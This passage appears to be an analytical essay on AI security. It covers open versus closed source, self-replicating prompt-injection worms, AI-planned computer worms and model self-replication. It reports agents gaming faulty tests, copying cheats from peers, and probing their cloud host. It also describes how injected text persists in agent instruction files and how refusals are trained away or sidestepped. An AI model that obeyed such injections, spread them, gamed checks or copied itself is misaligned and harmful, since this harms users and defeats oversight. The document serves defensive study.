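Some of this checking can happen before a report reaches the maintainers. In a pilot project by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Most projects have no such help. In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source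 projects*).

Valsorda thinks attackers probably face the same backlog of unchecked findings. That is true up to a point, but an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, while a maintainer who stops there leaves the rest for someone else to find. Stenberg expects the flood of findings to slow eventually, since these flaws already existed and fixing them is good. He says new findings already tend to be less serious. The danger is greatest until then, and Anderson's long-run result leaves out temporary effects of this kind.

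Published code can also reveal a repair before users have it. Programmers usually fix the main copy of a project first and add the change to released versions later. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) says that fixes missing from a release used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. An attacker can study such a fix to learn the flaw in the version people are still using. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such clues into working attacks. This weakens the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready. Private code hides the fix for longer, but attackers can still compare the old and new versions of a program once the patch comes out.

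### Proofs that rule out many flaws at once

Defenders can also use AI to prove that a program is free of certain flaws. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude do this for 123 open-source libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that no input below a certain size would cause a crash or memory error. A separate program checked the proofs.

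OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length as about 180 million lines. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was an overflow, the same general kind of flaw as the one in the 1988 finger server.

These proofs change the part of Anderson's analysis that favors attackers. Ordinary testing removes flaws one by one, so an attacker can always hope that one remains. A proof that covers every input leaves none of the flaws it rules out. Proofs are also one of the few tools that help defenders much more than attackers, since an attacker can't use a proof that a program is safe to break into it. Because the code was public, outsiders could do the work without getting access from 123 separate owners.

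The guarantees are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 routes into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most PCs and phones use other processors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, under the model's assumptions. For example, a proof that a login program never crashes does not show that it rejects wrong passwords.

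### Restricted models and closed source

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. When it announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it limited access to a small group of large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, as Neowin reports. The restriction helped those companies and anyone they reported flaws to, but other projects could not use the model to check their own code.

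Some organizations responded to AI bug-finding by closing their source. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, did so after five years as an open-source company. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compares publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault." The company still publishes a version for hobbyists but says it has rewritten important parts of the private version, such as the login code.

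England's NHS similarly made all its source code private by default from May 11, 2026, under staff guidance seen by Digital Health News (*NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*). The change followed reports of vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive use of Mythos, according to Willison (2026) in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*.

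Three days after that deadline, Britain's Government Digital Service advised public bodies to keep their code open by default. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026), accepts that publication gives attackers a modest advantage, which may grow with AI. But it considers unrepaired flaws a much greater risk, and warns that hiding code could make owners less eager to fix them. The makers of the forum software Discourse announced in *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source* that they would also keep their code public. Stenberg likewise says in his slides that going proprietary is "no fix."

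Anderson's model suggests that AI has made the case for secrecy somewhat stronger than these replies imply. He argued that companies with private code could do only a small part of the testing with their own staff, but AI can now do much more of it. If the company in the earlier example added the equivalent of 10 million hours of AI testing, all with access to the source, an attacker without the source would need about 60 million hours to find a flaw. Publishing the code would reduce that to 20 million.

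This threefold advantage depends on λ staying at 5, and AI may lower λ by making programs easier to analyze without their source. The advantage probably lasts longest for an online service such as Cal.com, because attackers can't download the program it runs on its own servers. The advantage also depends on the company doing the extra testing and repairing what it finds. If outsiders would have contributed most of that work, closing the source could leave the software less secure.

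Secrecy is also hard to restore once code has been public. The Government Digital Service warns that researchers or attackers may already have copied even little-known projects. Closing the NHS repositories mainly hides later changes, including fixes, to code the NHS had already published.

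## Language-model agents: text that copies itself

A flaw like the overflow in the finger server is in particular lines of code, so a programmer can repair it once someone finds it. Prompt injection doesn't depend on such a mistake, because it exploits the ability that makes an agent useful, which is following written instructions. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may follow them. If the instructions also make the agent copy them into its own messages or files, other agents may read them and do the same. This kind of text is called a self-replicating prompt, and since 2024 researchers have built several that work in test systems.

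### Why text can infect an agent

An agent can meet Cohen's three conditions without running any outside program. It reads text from strangers, writes to places that other agents read, and may treat any sentence it reads as an instruction.

Developers label the parts of a model's input so that the model can distinguish its user's request from other text, such as a web page. But the model receives the labels and the contents as one stream of text, and only its training makes it follow the labels. Willison describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models gave more weight to the style of a passage than to its label, and text in the style of a model's private reasoning could override its safety training.

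Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* calls this a version of an old problem, "data overlapping with control." AT&T's remedy for the toy whistle was a separate channel for control signals. That remedy is hard to apply to an agent because users often want it to act on someone else's words. A tenant might ask an agent to do whatever the landlord's email says, and the agent must then work out which requests the tenant would accept. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection against AI browsers might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

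### The loop and where to break it

A self-replicating prompt has to get through four steps, and a defense can stop the spread at any of them.

| Step | What has to happen | Defense | What the defense costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | An agent reads the attacker's text | Accept text only from known sources | The agent can't deal with strangers |
| Obedience | The agent treats the text as an instruction | Training against attacks, warnings | Little, but neither always works |
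| Copying | The agent writes the text where others will read it | Human approval, limits on tools | Delay, less automation |
| Re-reading | Another agent reads the copy, or the same agent reads it later | Checks on saved files, separation of agents | Some memory and cooperation |

An ordinary prompt injection works if its instructions reach an agent and the agent follows them. A defense that acts later, when the agent would pass the text on, can therefore end an outbreak without helping the first victim, whose files the agent may already have deleted.

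The copy also has to be accurate enough to work. A conventional worm copies its code exactly, but language models tend to summarize and rephrase. If a model leaves out the instruction to copy the text, that version won't spread further.

### From Morris II to working agents

Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built Morris II in 2024 and named it after the 1988 worm, according to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. It attacked an email assistant that kept old messages in a database and looked up relevant ones when writing a reply. According to a researcher quoted in Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, a stored message made the model, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, put private data into its reply, which then infected the recipient's database. Another version hid the malicious text in an image. In the same year,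 Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* extended the idea to agents that pass work to one another.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, objected that Morris II used a simplified assistant and never gained lasting control of it. In March 2026 they tested a worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the agent whose control pages users had left exposed. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations. At the start of each session, it loads text files containing its standing instructions. The worm got the agent to add the worm's text to one of these files, so the text took effect again at every restart. The agent then passed the worm on in group chats.

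Zhang and colleagues tested each combination of three infection routes, three payloads and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. The worm succeeded in 63% of them. Its success rate was highest, at 82%, when it traveled in a "skill", an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace. The other two routes, a link to a web page and a direct message containing the text, must therefore have averaged about 54%. With skills and links, each new victim fetches the same original, but with direct messages the models had to reproduce the text themselves, and their changes were the main reason chains died out. The longest chains still covered five hops from agent to agent.

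If the worm succeeded 63% of the time at every hop, an infected agent that reached two others would infect 1.26 of them on average. That is above the epidemic threshold of one, so an outbreak could grow even though any single chain would complete five hops only about 10% of the time.

OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the worm completely in these tests, but the controls that would break the loop were off in every public configuration that Zhang and colleagues examined. The worm also infected Hermes Agent, a separately written program, at similar rates.

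*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) describes an attack on three other agent systems, which were left unnamed while their developers prepared repairs. Many agents check a task file for work at scheduled times. In the attack, an agent saved a stranger's text in this file, read it back at the next check and posted it in a shared chat, where another agent picked it up. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. The text infected three agents in a row on each system, and three in a chain that crossed from one system to another.

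Zha and Wang conclude that the weakness lies more in how people build agents than in any particular model, but their evidence is thin. The attack worked every time, but they tested it on only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were small and already old. AgentWorm's success had varied widely among the five models it was tested on.

The permissions test is more useful. With messaging switched off, an agent could stay infected but not infect others. With file writing switched off, it could pass the text on but not keep it. Only switching off both stopped the attack altogether, but that also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

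Zha and Wang therefore propose tracking where text comes from. If an agent saves something after reading a stranger's message, the system marks the file as tainted. The agent may not load that file again while it can still send messages or change important files. They prove that this prevents a worm from persisting, provided the system checks every file the agent loads and never loses a mark. They also report that agents could still do their ordinary work, though they tested the defense on only one of the three systems.

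The drawbacks may be greater in daily use. An agent that answers email reads strangers' text all day, so most of its notes would soon be tainted, even if they were harmless. Cohen's flow-distance policy had the same problem. The Biba model had long treated reading less trusted information as a danger, although Zha and Wang also say that agents reverse a traditional assumption because reading is more dangerous than writing.

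According to Willison, Håkon Måløy showed in July 2026 that Word documents can carry a self-replicating prompt. When someone drafts with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and uses an infected document as a source, Copilot may follow the hidden instructions, change the draft and copy the instructions into it. That draft can then infect other drafts, even if the original document is gone. Melissa also traveled in Word documents, but it was a macro that mailed itself. Måløy's prompt is copied only when someone uses an infected document as a source, so it would probably spread slowly. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published, but there was still no fix for the whole class of attack.

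### OpenAI's examples

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist." *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company had found the attacks in June with GPT-Red, a system it trained to attack its own models. In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent complied, so its reply contained the hidden instructions too.

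Other examples did more damage. A false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A false note about the agent's earlier work led it to remove a security scan from a program's build script. In Slack, a workplace chat service, a trail of messages drew an agent away from its task step by step until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

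All of this happened in simulations. Each of OpenAI's examples shows one agent receiving the text, obeying it and copying it, but none shows another agent reading the copy and passing it on. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) adds that the email and file attacks worked on a model based on the small GPT-5.4-mini, while the Slack attack worked on the larger GPT-5.5.

OpenAI said it published the examples because the type of attack was new, but Morris II had done much the same two years earlier, and AgentWorm had already produced chains. OpenAI added evidence that an AI attacker can find self-copying text by itself, although OpenAI had made copying one of the attacker's goals.

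### Beliefs that agents pass on

A self-replicating prompt can also work by persuasion. In August 2026, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues) tested whether agents would adopt a belief and recruit others to it. Six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One had standing instructions to hold a belief and spread it, and could only send messages. To find persuasive wording, the researchers had a model rewrite these instructions over several generations and selected the versions that spread best.

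Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two, that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans, were harmful. At the end of each run, a model read every agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a score of 3, for clear support of the belief, counted as an infection.

Some agents acted on the beliefs they had adopted. A team of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 started a project to preserve whale sounds. In a run involving the belief in AI supremacy, agents stopped coding and began probing the cloud system they were running on.

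Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models may resist harmful beliefs better, though these models also differ in other ways.

The team's layout also affected how easily beliefs spread. When the infected agent could message all five others, beliefs spread fairly easily. When it could message only one, which could then message the rest, few beliefs got past that second agent. The effect resembles cutting the link from Bob to Carol, except that here one agent's resistance limits the spread. The result probably overstates how much this layout protects a team, because the researchers had selected the wording in the fully connected layout, and wording selected for the harder layout might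 have spread more.

They also tested chains of agents that met briefly and lost their working memory between conversations. Agents with no task or identity of their own were easier to infect.

Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost totally immune to mind viruses. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited threat." The viruses often fail when the model or setup changes, take some effort to create, and are fairly easy to block. The researchers expect larger and more capable groups of agents to strain these protections more.

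This is good evidence about how beliefs spread within a team but not about how they enter it, because the researchers infected the first agent themselves. It may also be weak evidence about disguised commands. A model that rejects AI supremacy may still obey a false system warning, since deleting a folder can look like routine maintenance. AgentWorm's payloads also used neutral, technical language.

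### Cheating that spread without an attacker

Bad behavior can spread among agents even if nobody writes a text to spread it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a fault in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test wrongly rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test.

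Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

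An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Agents can learn a way to pass the test even from a rejected cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cases directly, because at most six of the 191, or about 3%, could see its work. Some agents probably began cheating independently and influenced their own neighbors. Agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail.

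The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. In one experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

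The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating also spread in a run of 100 Google DeepMind agents that were proving mathematical statements. One agent found a way to make the checker accept false proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the false ones, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. tbreak reports that the exploit helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

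Something similar may have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test reached outside systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says unwanted behavior seems to have spread through a message board the agents used. How much the board contributed is unclear, because agents probably found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

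In these cases, the agents copied a method that worked, although no text told them to. Filters that look for injected instructions would therefore have found nothing. A better remedy is to keep bad work out of the shared record, which requires a checker that the agents can't fool.

### Comparing the defenses

OpenAI's main defense is to train its models against GPT-Red, which adjusts its attacks based on the target's responses while the target learns to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says that OpenAI needed a stronger attacker because its latest models had already reached the top of the usual tests for resistance. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model, compared with under 23% on GPT-5.6.

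This kind of training takes almost no features away from users, but it protects best against attacks like those the attacker can find. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that use images or take several turns, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). One version of Morris II used images. OpenAI has since added self-copying to GPT-Red's goals.

Warnings are even easier to add. They worked well against the mind viruses and also reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. An agent's behavior also depends on what else it has read, so a warning is less reliable when the system itself seems to allow the behavior.

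In a public challenge that Willison describes, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an OpenClaw agent by email, and none succeeded. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules about what it should never do in response to an email. The challenge can't show how much of the agent's resistance came from the rules and how much from the model.

Another approach is to limit what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-support worker whose employer limits the refunds they can give because some customers will lie. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode similarly restricts connections to the web and other services. The Hacker News notes that this disables some useful features.

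Willison warns against the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents an injection from stealing data, but a worm needs only untrusted text and a way to write to other agents. An email assistant with no access to private files could still spread a worm, because it has to read untrusted text and write to others to answer email. A limit on new recipients, like Williamson's email throttle, would stop an infected assistant from suddenly writing to everyone in the address book, but not a worm that added itself to ordinary replies.

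Human approval is less safe than it sounds, because people who have to approve something every few minutes tend to stop reading. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request in their sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic says the automatic filter in its programming tool Claude Code would have blocked 89% of these commands.

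Approval might work better if an agent asked only before unusual actions, but a self-replicating prompt can spread through ordinary ones, such as email replies. Replies often quote the original message, so if the text in OpenAI's example had not also asked for Spanish, a user checking the reply would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

Anthropic's filter also did well against prompt injection. An outside company made 720 attempts in 72 scenarios against three recent Claude models, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But attempts in the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the true rate could be as high as 4%.

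Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that got past the filter about 80% of the time. The attack used a malicious download instead of injected instructions, so it doesn't contradict the test result. In a few runs, the filter stopped Claude from shutting down the harmful program. Rehberger recommends running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to passwords or private folders. This advice agrees with the AgentWorm result and doesn't rely on the model recognizing the attack.

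### How large the danger is now

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler thinks that the first big AI attack could be such a worm. He imagines attackers who spend months collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where agents might read text. They strike once most people have an AI system reading their messages, which he thinks could happen in late 2026 or early 2027.

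The epidemic threshold shows why waiting might be worthwhile. Suppose an infected agent sends its text to 20 people before someone stops it. Some of them have an agent that reads and answers email without asking them first, and each of those agents has some chance of obeying the text and copying it.

| Recipients with such an agent | Agents reached by each infected agent | Success rate needed for the outbreak to grow |
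|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | Growth is impossible |
| 20% | 4 | Above 25% |
| 80% | 16 | Above about 6% |

Miessler is therefore right that the spread of agents could turn a harmless attack into a serious one, even if the agents got no worse. But developers can use that time to train more resistant models. Success rates were already below 10% for every model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Those rates average in many failed attempts, and a worm's author would choose an attack that worked well. On the other hand, a worm must also produce a working copy of itself, which the competition did not require. The verdict of "currently limited" seems right for agents with recent models, a warning and a sandbox, but many OpenClaw users have none of these.

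So far there is no confirmed case of a self-replicating prompt spreading among agents in ordinary use. The most obvious place to look is Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post. InternetUA's *ШІ не захопив світ, але проблема вже існує* (2026) reports that about 2.6% of Moltbook posts contained prompt injections, and DavidTKeane's *moltbook-agent-social-ai-prompt-injection-dataset* lists about 3,080 findings. These figures show that people or agents posted many injections, but not that any agent obeyed one and passed it on.

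More dramatic stories about Moltbook have weak support. Some commentators thought its agents had built their own service to keep copies of themselves alive. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next* reports that this could not be confirmed and that a person was more likely trying to get cryptocurrency from OpenClaw users. Similarly, Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, said on CNBC that the head of an AI laboratory believed models in training had left self-replicating code on public websites. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停* cites only one documented example in support, OpenAI's report of its own simulations.

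If an outbreak began, the companies that host the most popular models could act much as npm did against Shai-Hulud. They could filter known versions of the text or add a warning to every customer's agent within hours. Nobody could do this for agents whose owners run a downloaded model on their own computers.

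## Open-weight models and worms that reason

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it or change the model for everyone. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't change the copies people have downloaded or stop anyone from using them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities therefore creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." In June 2026, researchers demonstrated one such misuse, a worm that runs on a downloaded model and works out how to break into each machine it finds.

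### What a developer gives up

Developers train most models to refuse requests such as breaking into a stranger's server. With a hosted model, a user can only try to talk it out of refusing, and the company may notice and close the account. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) cites Dmitrii Volkov's 2024 work on training away the refusals of Meta's Llama 3 in minutes. The developer can't see this happen because the model is running on someone else's computer.

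An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

Nobody can recall published source code either, but its maintainers can still repair it. When the maintainers of curl fix a flaw, they publish a new version, and users have good reason to install it because the flaw puts them at risk. Atkinson objects that nobody can make every user of an open model install a fix, and that many run outdated copies, but this is equally true of ordinary software. The bigger difference is that people misusing a model don't want the fix. If Moonshot published a version of Kimi that refused more firmly, a person using the old one to break into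 computers would keep it.

When a weakness in a model endangers the model's own user, open weights work much like open source code. If a developer releases a model that better resists prompt injection, people who run agents on the old one will probably want to switch.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions that attacks ordinary computers, whereas a self-replicating prompt needs an AI agent to read it. Earlier worms carried a fixed list of attacks, even those with several ways into a machine, such as Morris's worm and Nimda. The Toronto worm uses a language model to examine each new machine, guess at a weakness, try to exploit it, and revise the plan if the attempt fails. When it gains control, it installs a copy of itself that looks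 for more machines.

The model, released in 2025, was free to download and small enough to run on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Earlier evaluators had mostly dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues thought these models lacked technical knowledge more than reasoning ability, so they wrote software that supplied relevant facts as the model needed them and recorded what it had already tried. They withheld the model's name and much of the software's design to make their work harder for criminals to copy.

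Most office computers can't run even a small model of this kind. If the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it can install the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines can send their queries to that machine. Once the worm is spreading, the infected machines supply the computing power and the attacker pays nothing for each new infection. No AI company can stop the worm by closing an account, because it doesn't use one. Switching off one GPU doesn't stop it either, since the copies can switch to another.

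The test network had 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. They ran various versions of Linux and Windows. Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one known weakness, such as a software flaw or a default password. They released the worm 15 times, each time from a single machine, and let it run for seven days without human help.

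On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62% of the network). The paper gives the share of machines taken over as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses, not by the 33 machines. In some runs, the chain of copies reached seven generations.

Only 44% of attempts gained full control of a machine. In about two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. Repeated attempts made up for this, because a second copy of the worm could attack a machine after the first had failed. If attempts were independent, at least one in three would succeed 82% of the time, though some machines were much harder to compromise than others.

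The worm took about five days to reach half the network, while Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm was slow because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Its early growth was also roughly linear, at a little over three machines a day, rather than exponential as the growth equation predicts, so additional copies seem to have added little speed even then. That might change on a larger network, with more easy targets to split among the copies.

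### Why one patch is not enough

Patching a single flaw can stop a worm with one built-in attack. In the growth equation for the Toronto worm, N includes every machine with a weakness that the model can find and use.

Suppose a company's machines have ten unrelated flaws, each present on 10% of them. A worm that exploits only one of these flaws can infect 10% of the machines, and one patch stops it. A worm that exploits all ten can infect 65%. Patching one flaw everywhere lowers that to 61%, and the company would have to patch six to lower it to about a third.

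Some of the weaknesses in the test were configuration mistakes, so they had no patch. The worm's copies also shared the passwords they found, so a password from one machine could open another. NotPetya had spread to fully patched computers in a similar way.

The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. Three additional machines had such flaws, published in April and May 2026. Guan and colleagues supplied public information about them, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An attacker could therefore keep adding newly published flaws to the worm's reference material. If owners patch as slowly as they did for Code Red, such a worm would have plenty of time to exploit those flaws.

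### What the test made easy

A real network would be a harder target than the test network, which had no security software and nobody defending it. Most machines on a real network might have no weakness the worm could use, and the network would probably have some security software. Every machine on the test network could also connect to every other, which Guan and colleagues call the worst case. They say even basic segmentation would greatly limit the worm's reach. Segmentation doesn't require knowing which flaw the worm will use, so it should work about as well against this worm as against an older one.

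The test also provided computing power that an attacker would have to steal. Guan and colleagues ran the model for all the worm's copies on a shared pool of GPUs so that they could run several experiments at once. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a victim's GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. The experiments therefore show that the worm can spread and that it can steal computing power, but they do not show a full outbreak that depended on both. Five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs, and many offices have none powerful enough to run the model.

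The worm could be more dangerous than it looked in the experiment, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding. It left obvious traces, such as connections on unusual ports, which a criminal would try to remove. Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or a copy failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. It could not change the controls that contained it, because the researchers had placed them outside the virtual machines.

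Page (2026) notes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that not every expert saw cause for panic. That seems reasonable for now, because a worm that needs five days to take half of an undefended network gives a company with working alarms a good chance of noticing it. But faster chips and better models would shorten that time.

### Can a model copy itself?

The Toronto worm mainly copied its own program and relied on a model running elsewhere. Other researchers have tested whether a model can move its weights to another machine and run them there. In 2025, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, direct access to the target machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model succeeded 70% of the time.

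Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, made the task harder by requiring the model to break into the target first. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered questions. The table shows some of their results, both including and excluding attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Weights | Attempts | Refusals | Success, all attempts | Success, excluding refusals |
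|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 40 | 4 | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 82 | 46 | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 124 | 77 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 11 | 27% | 33% |

Air and colleagues emphasize the last column, where GPT-5.4 and the small Qwen3.6-27B are equal. That column is the better guide to an open-weight model, because an attacker can train away its refusals, or often get past them just by describing the task as a hacking competition. A closed model's refusals matter more, since the attacker can't remove them and the company may notice repeated attempts. Qwen3.6-27B may therefore be more useful to a criminal than GPT-5.4.

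The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Their results show how well open models may do this task once they catch up.

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. In repeated tests, which measure reliability better than a single demonstration, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, excluding refusals.

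For an outbreak to pass the epidemic threshold at a 33% success rate, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable machines before someone removed it. At a 6% rate, it would have to attack about 16.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the machines in these tests were easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw and no defenses, and its web application held login details for the whole machine. The researchers also gave the model the target's address. Outside a laboratory, the model would have to find vulnerable servers with large GPUs, which the researchers say are scarce. They think this is probably the main obstacle.

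Copying a large model is also easy to notice. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer's single packet. But large transfers are routine at companies that run AI models, which are also the companies with the GPUs needed to run a copy.

Smaller models may remove some of these obstacles. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports experiments in which cheap TV boxes ran capable models. Anthropic's security testers think worms built on small models may soon be able to spread across such devices, as Mirai did without AI.

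These experiments measure whether models can make copies when researchers tell them to. According to Air and colleagues, the British institute has seen no model try this spontaneously in its evaluations, although success rates in its tests of the skill rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about models acting on their own, but not about criminals, who can give the instruction themselves.

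### How much risk does one more release add?

Supporters of open weights often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what attackers can already do with other tools. Criminals already have automated hacking kits and misuse closed models. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude Code carried out 80% to 90% of the work. Semafor mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI to plan attacks.

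Atkinson calls this argument "either misguided or disingenuous" and compares it to a chemical company excusing its pollution because others have already polluted the water. The comparison weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a supporter can agree that extra pollution does extra harm and still ask how much a particular release adds. Atkinson argues more convincingly that generative AI is valuable because it produces useful work cheaply and in large amounts, and that this should help attackers too.

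Researchers could directly measure how much risk the model adds to the Toronto worm by releasing an ordinary worm with a large library of ready-made attacks onto the same 33 machines and comparing the results.

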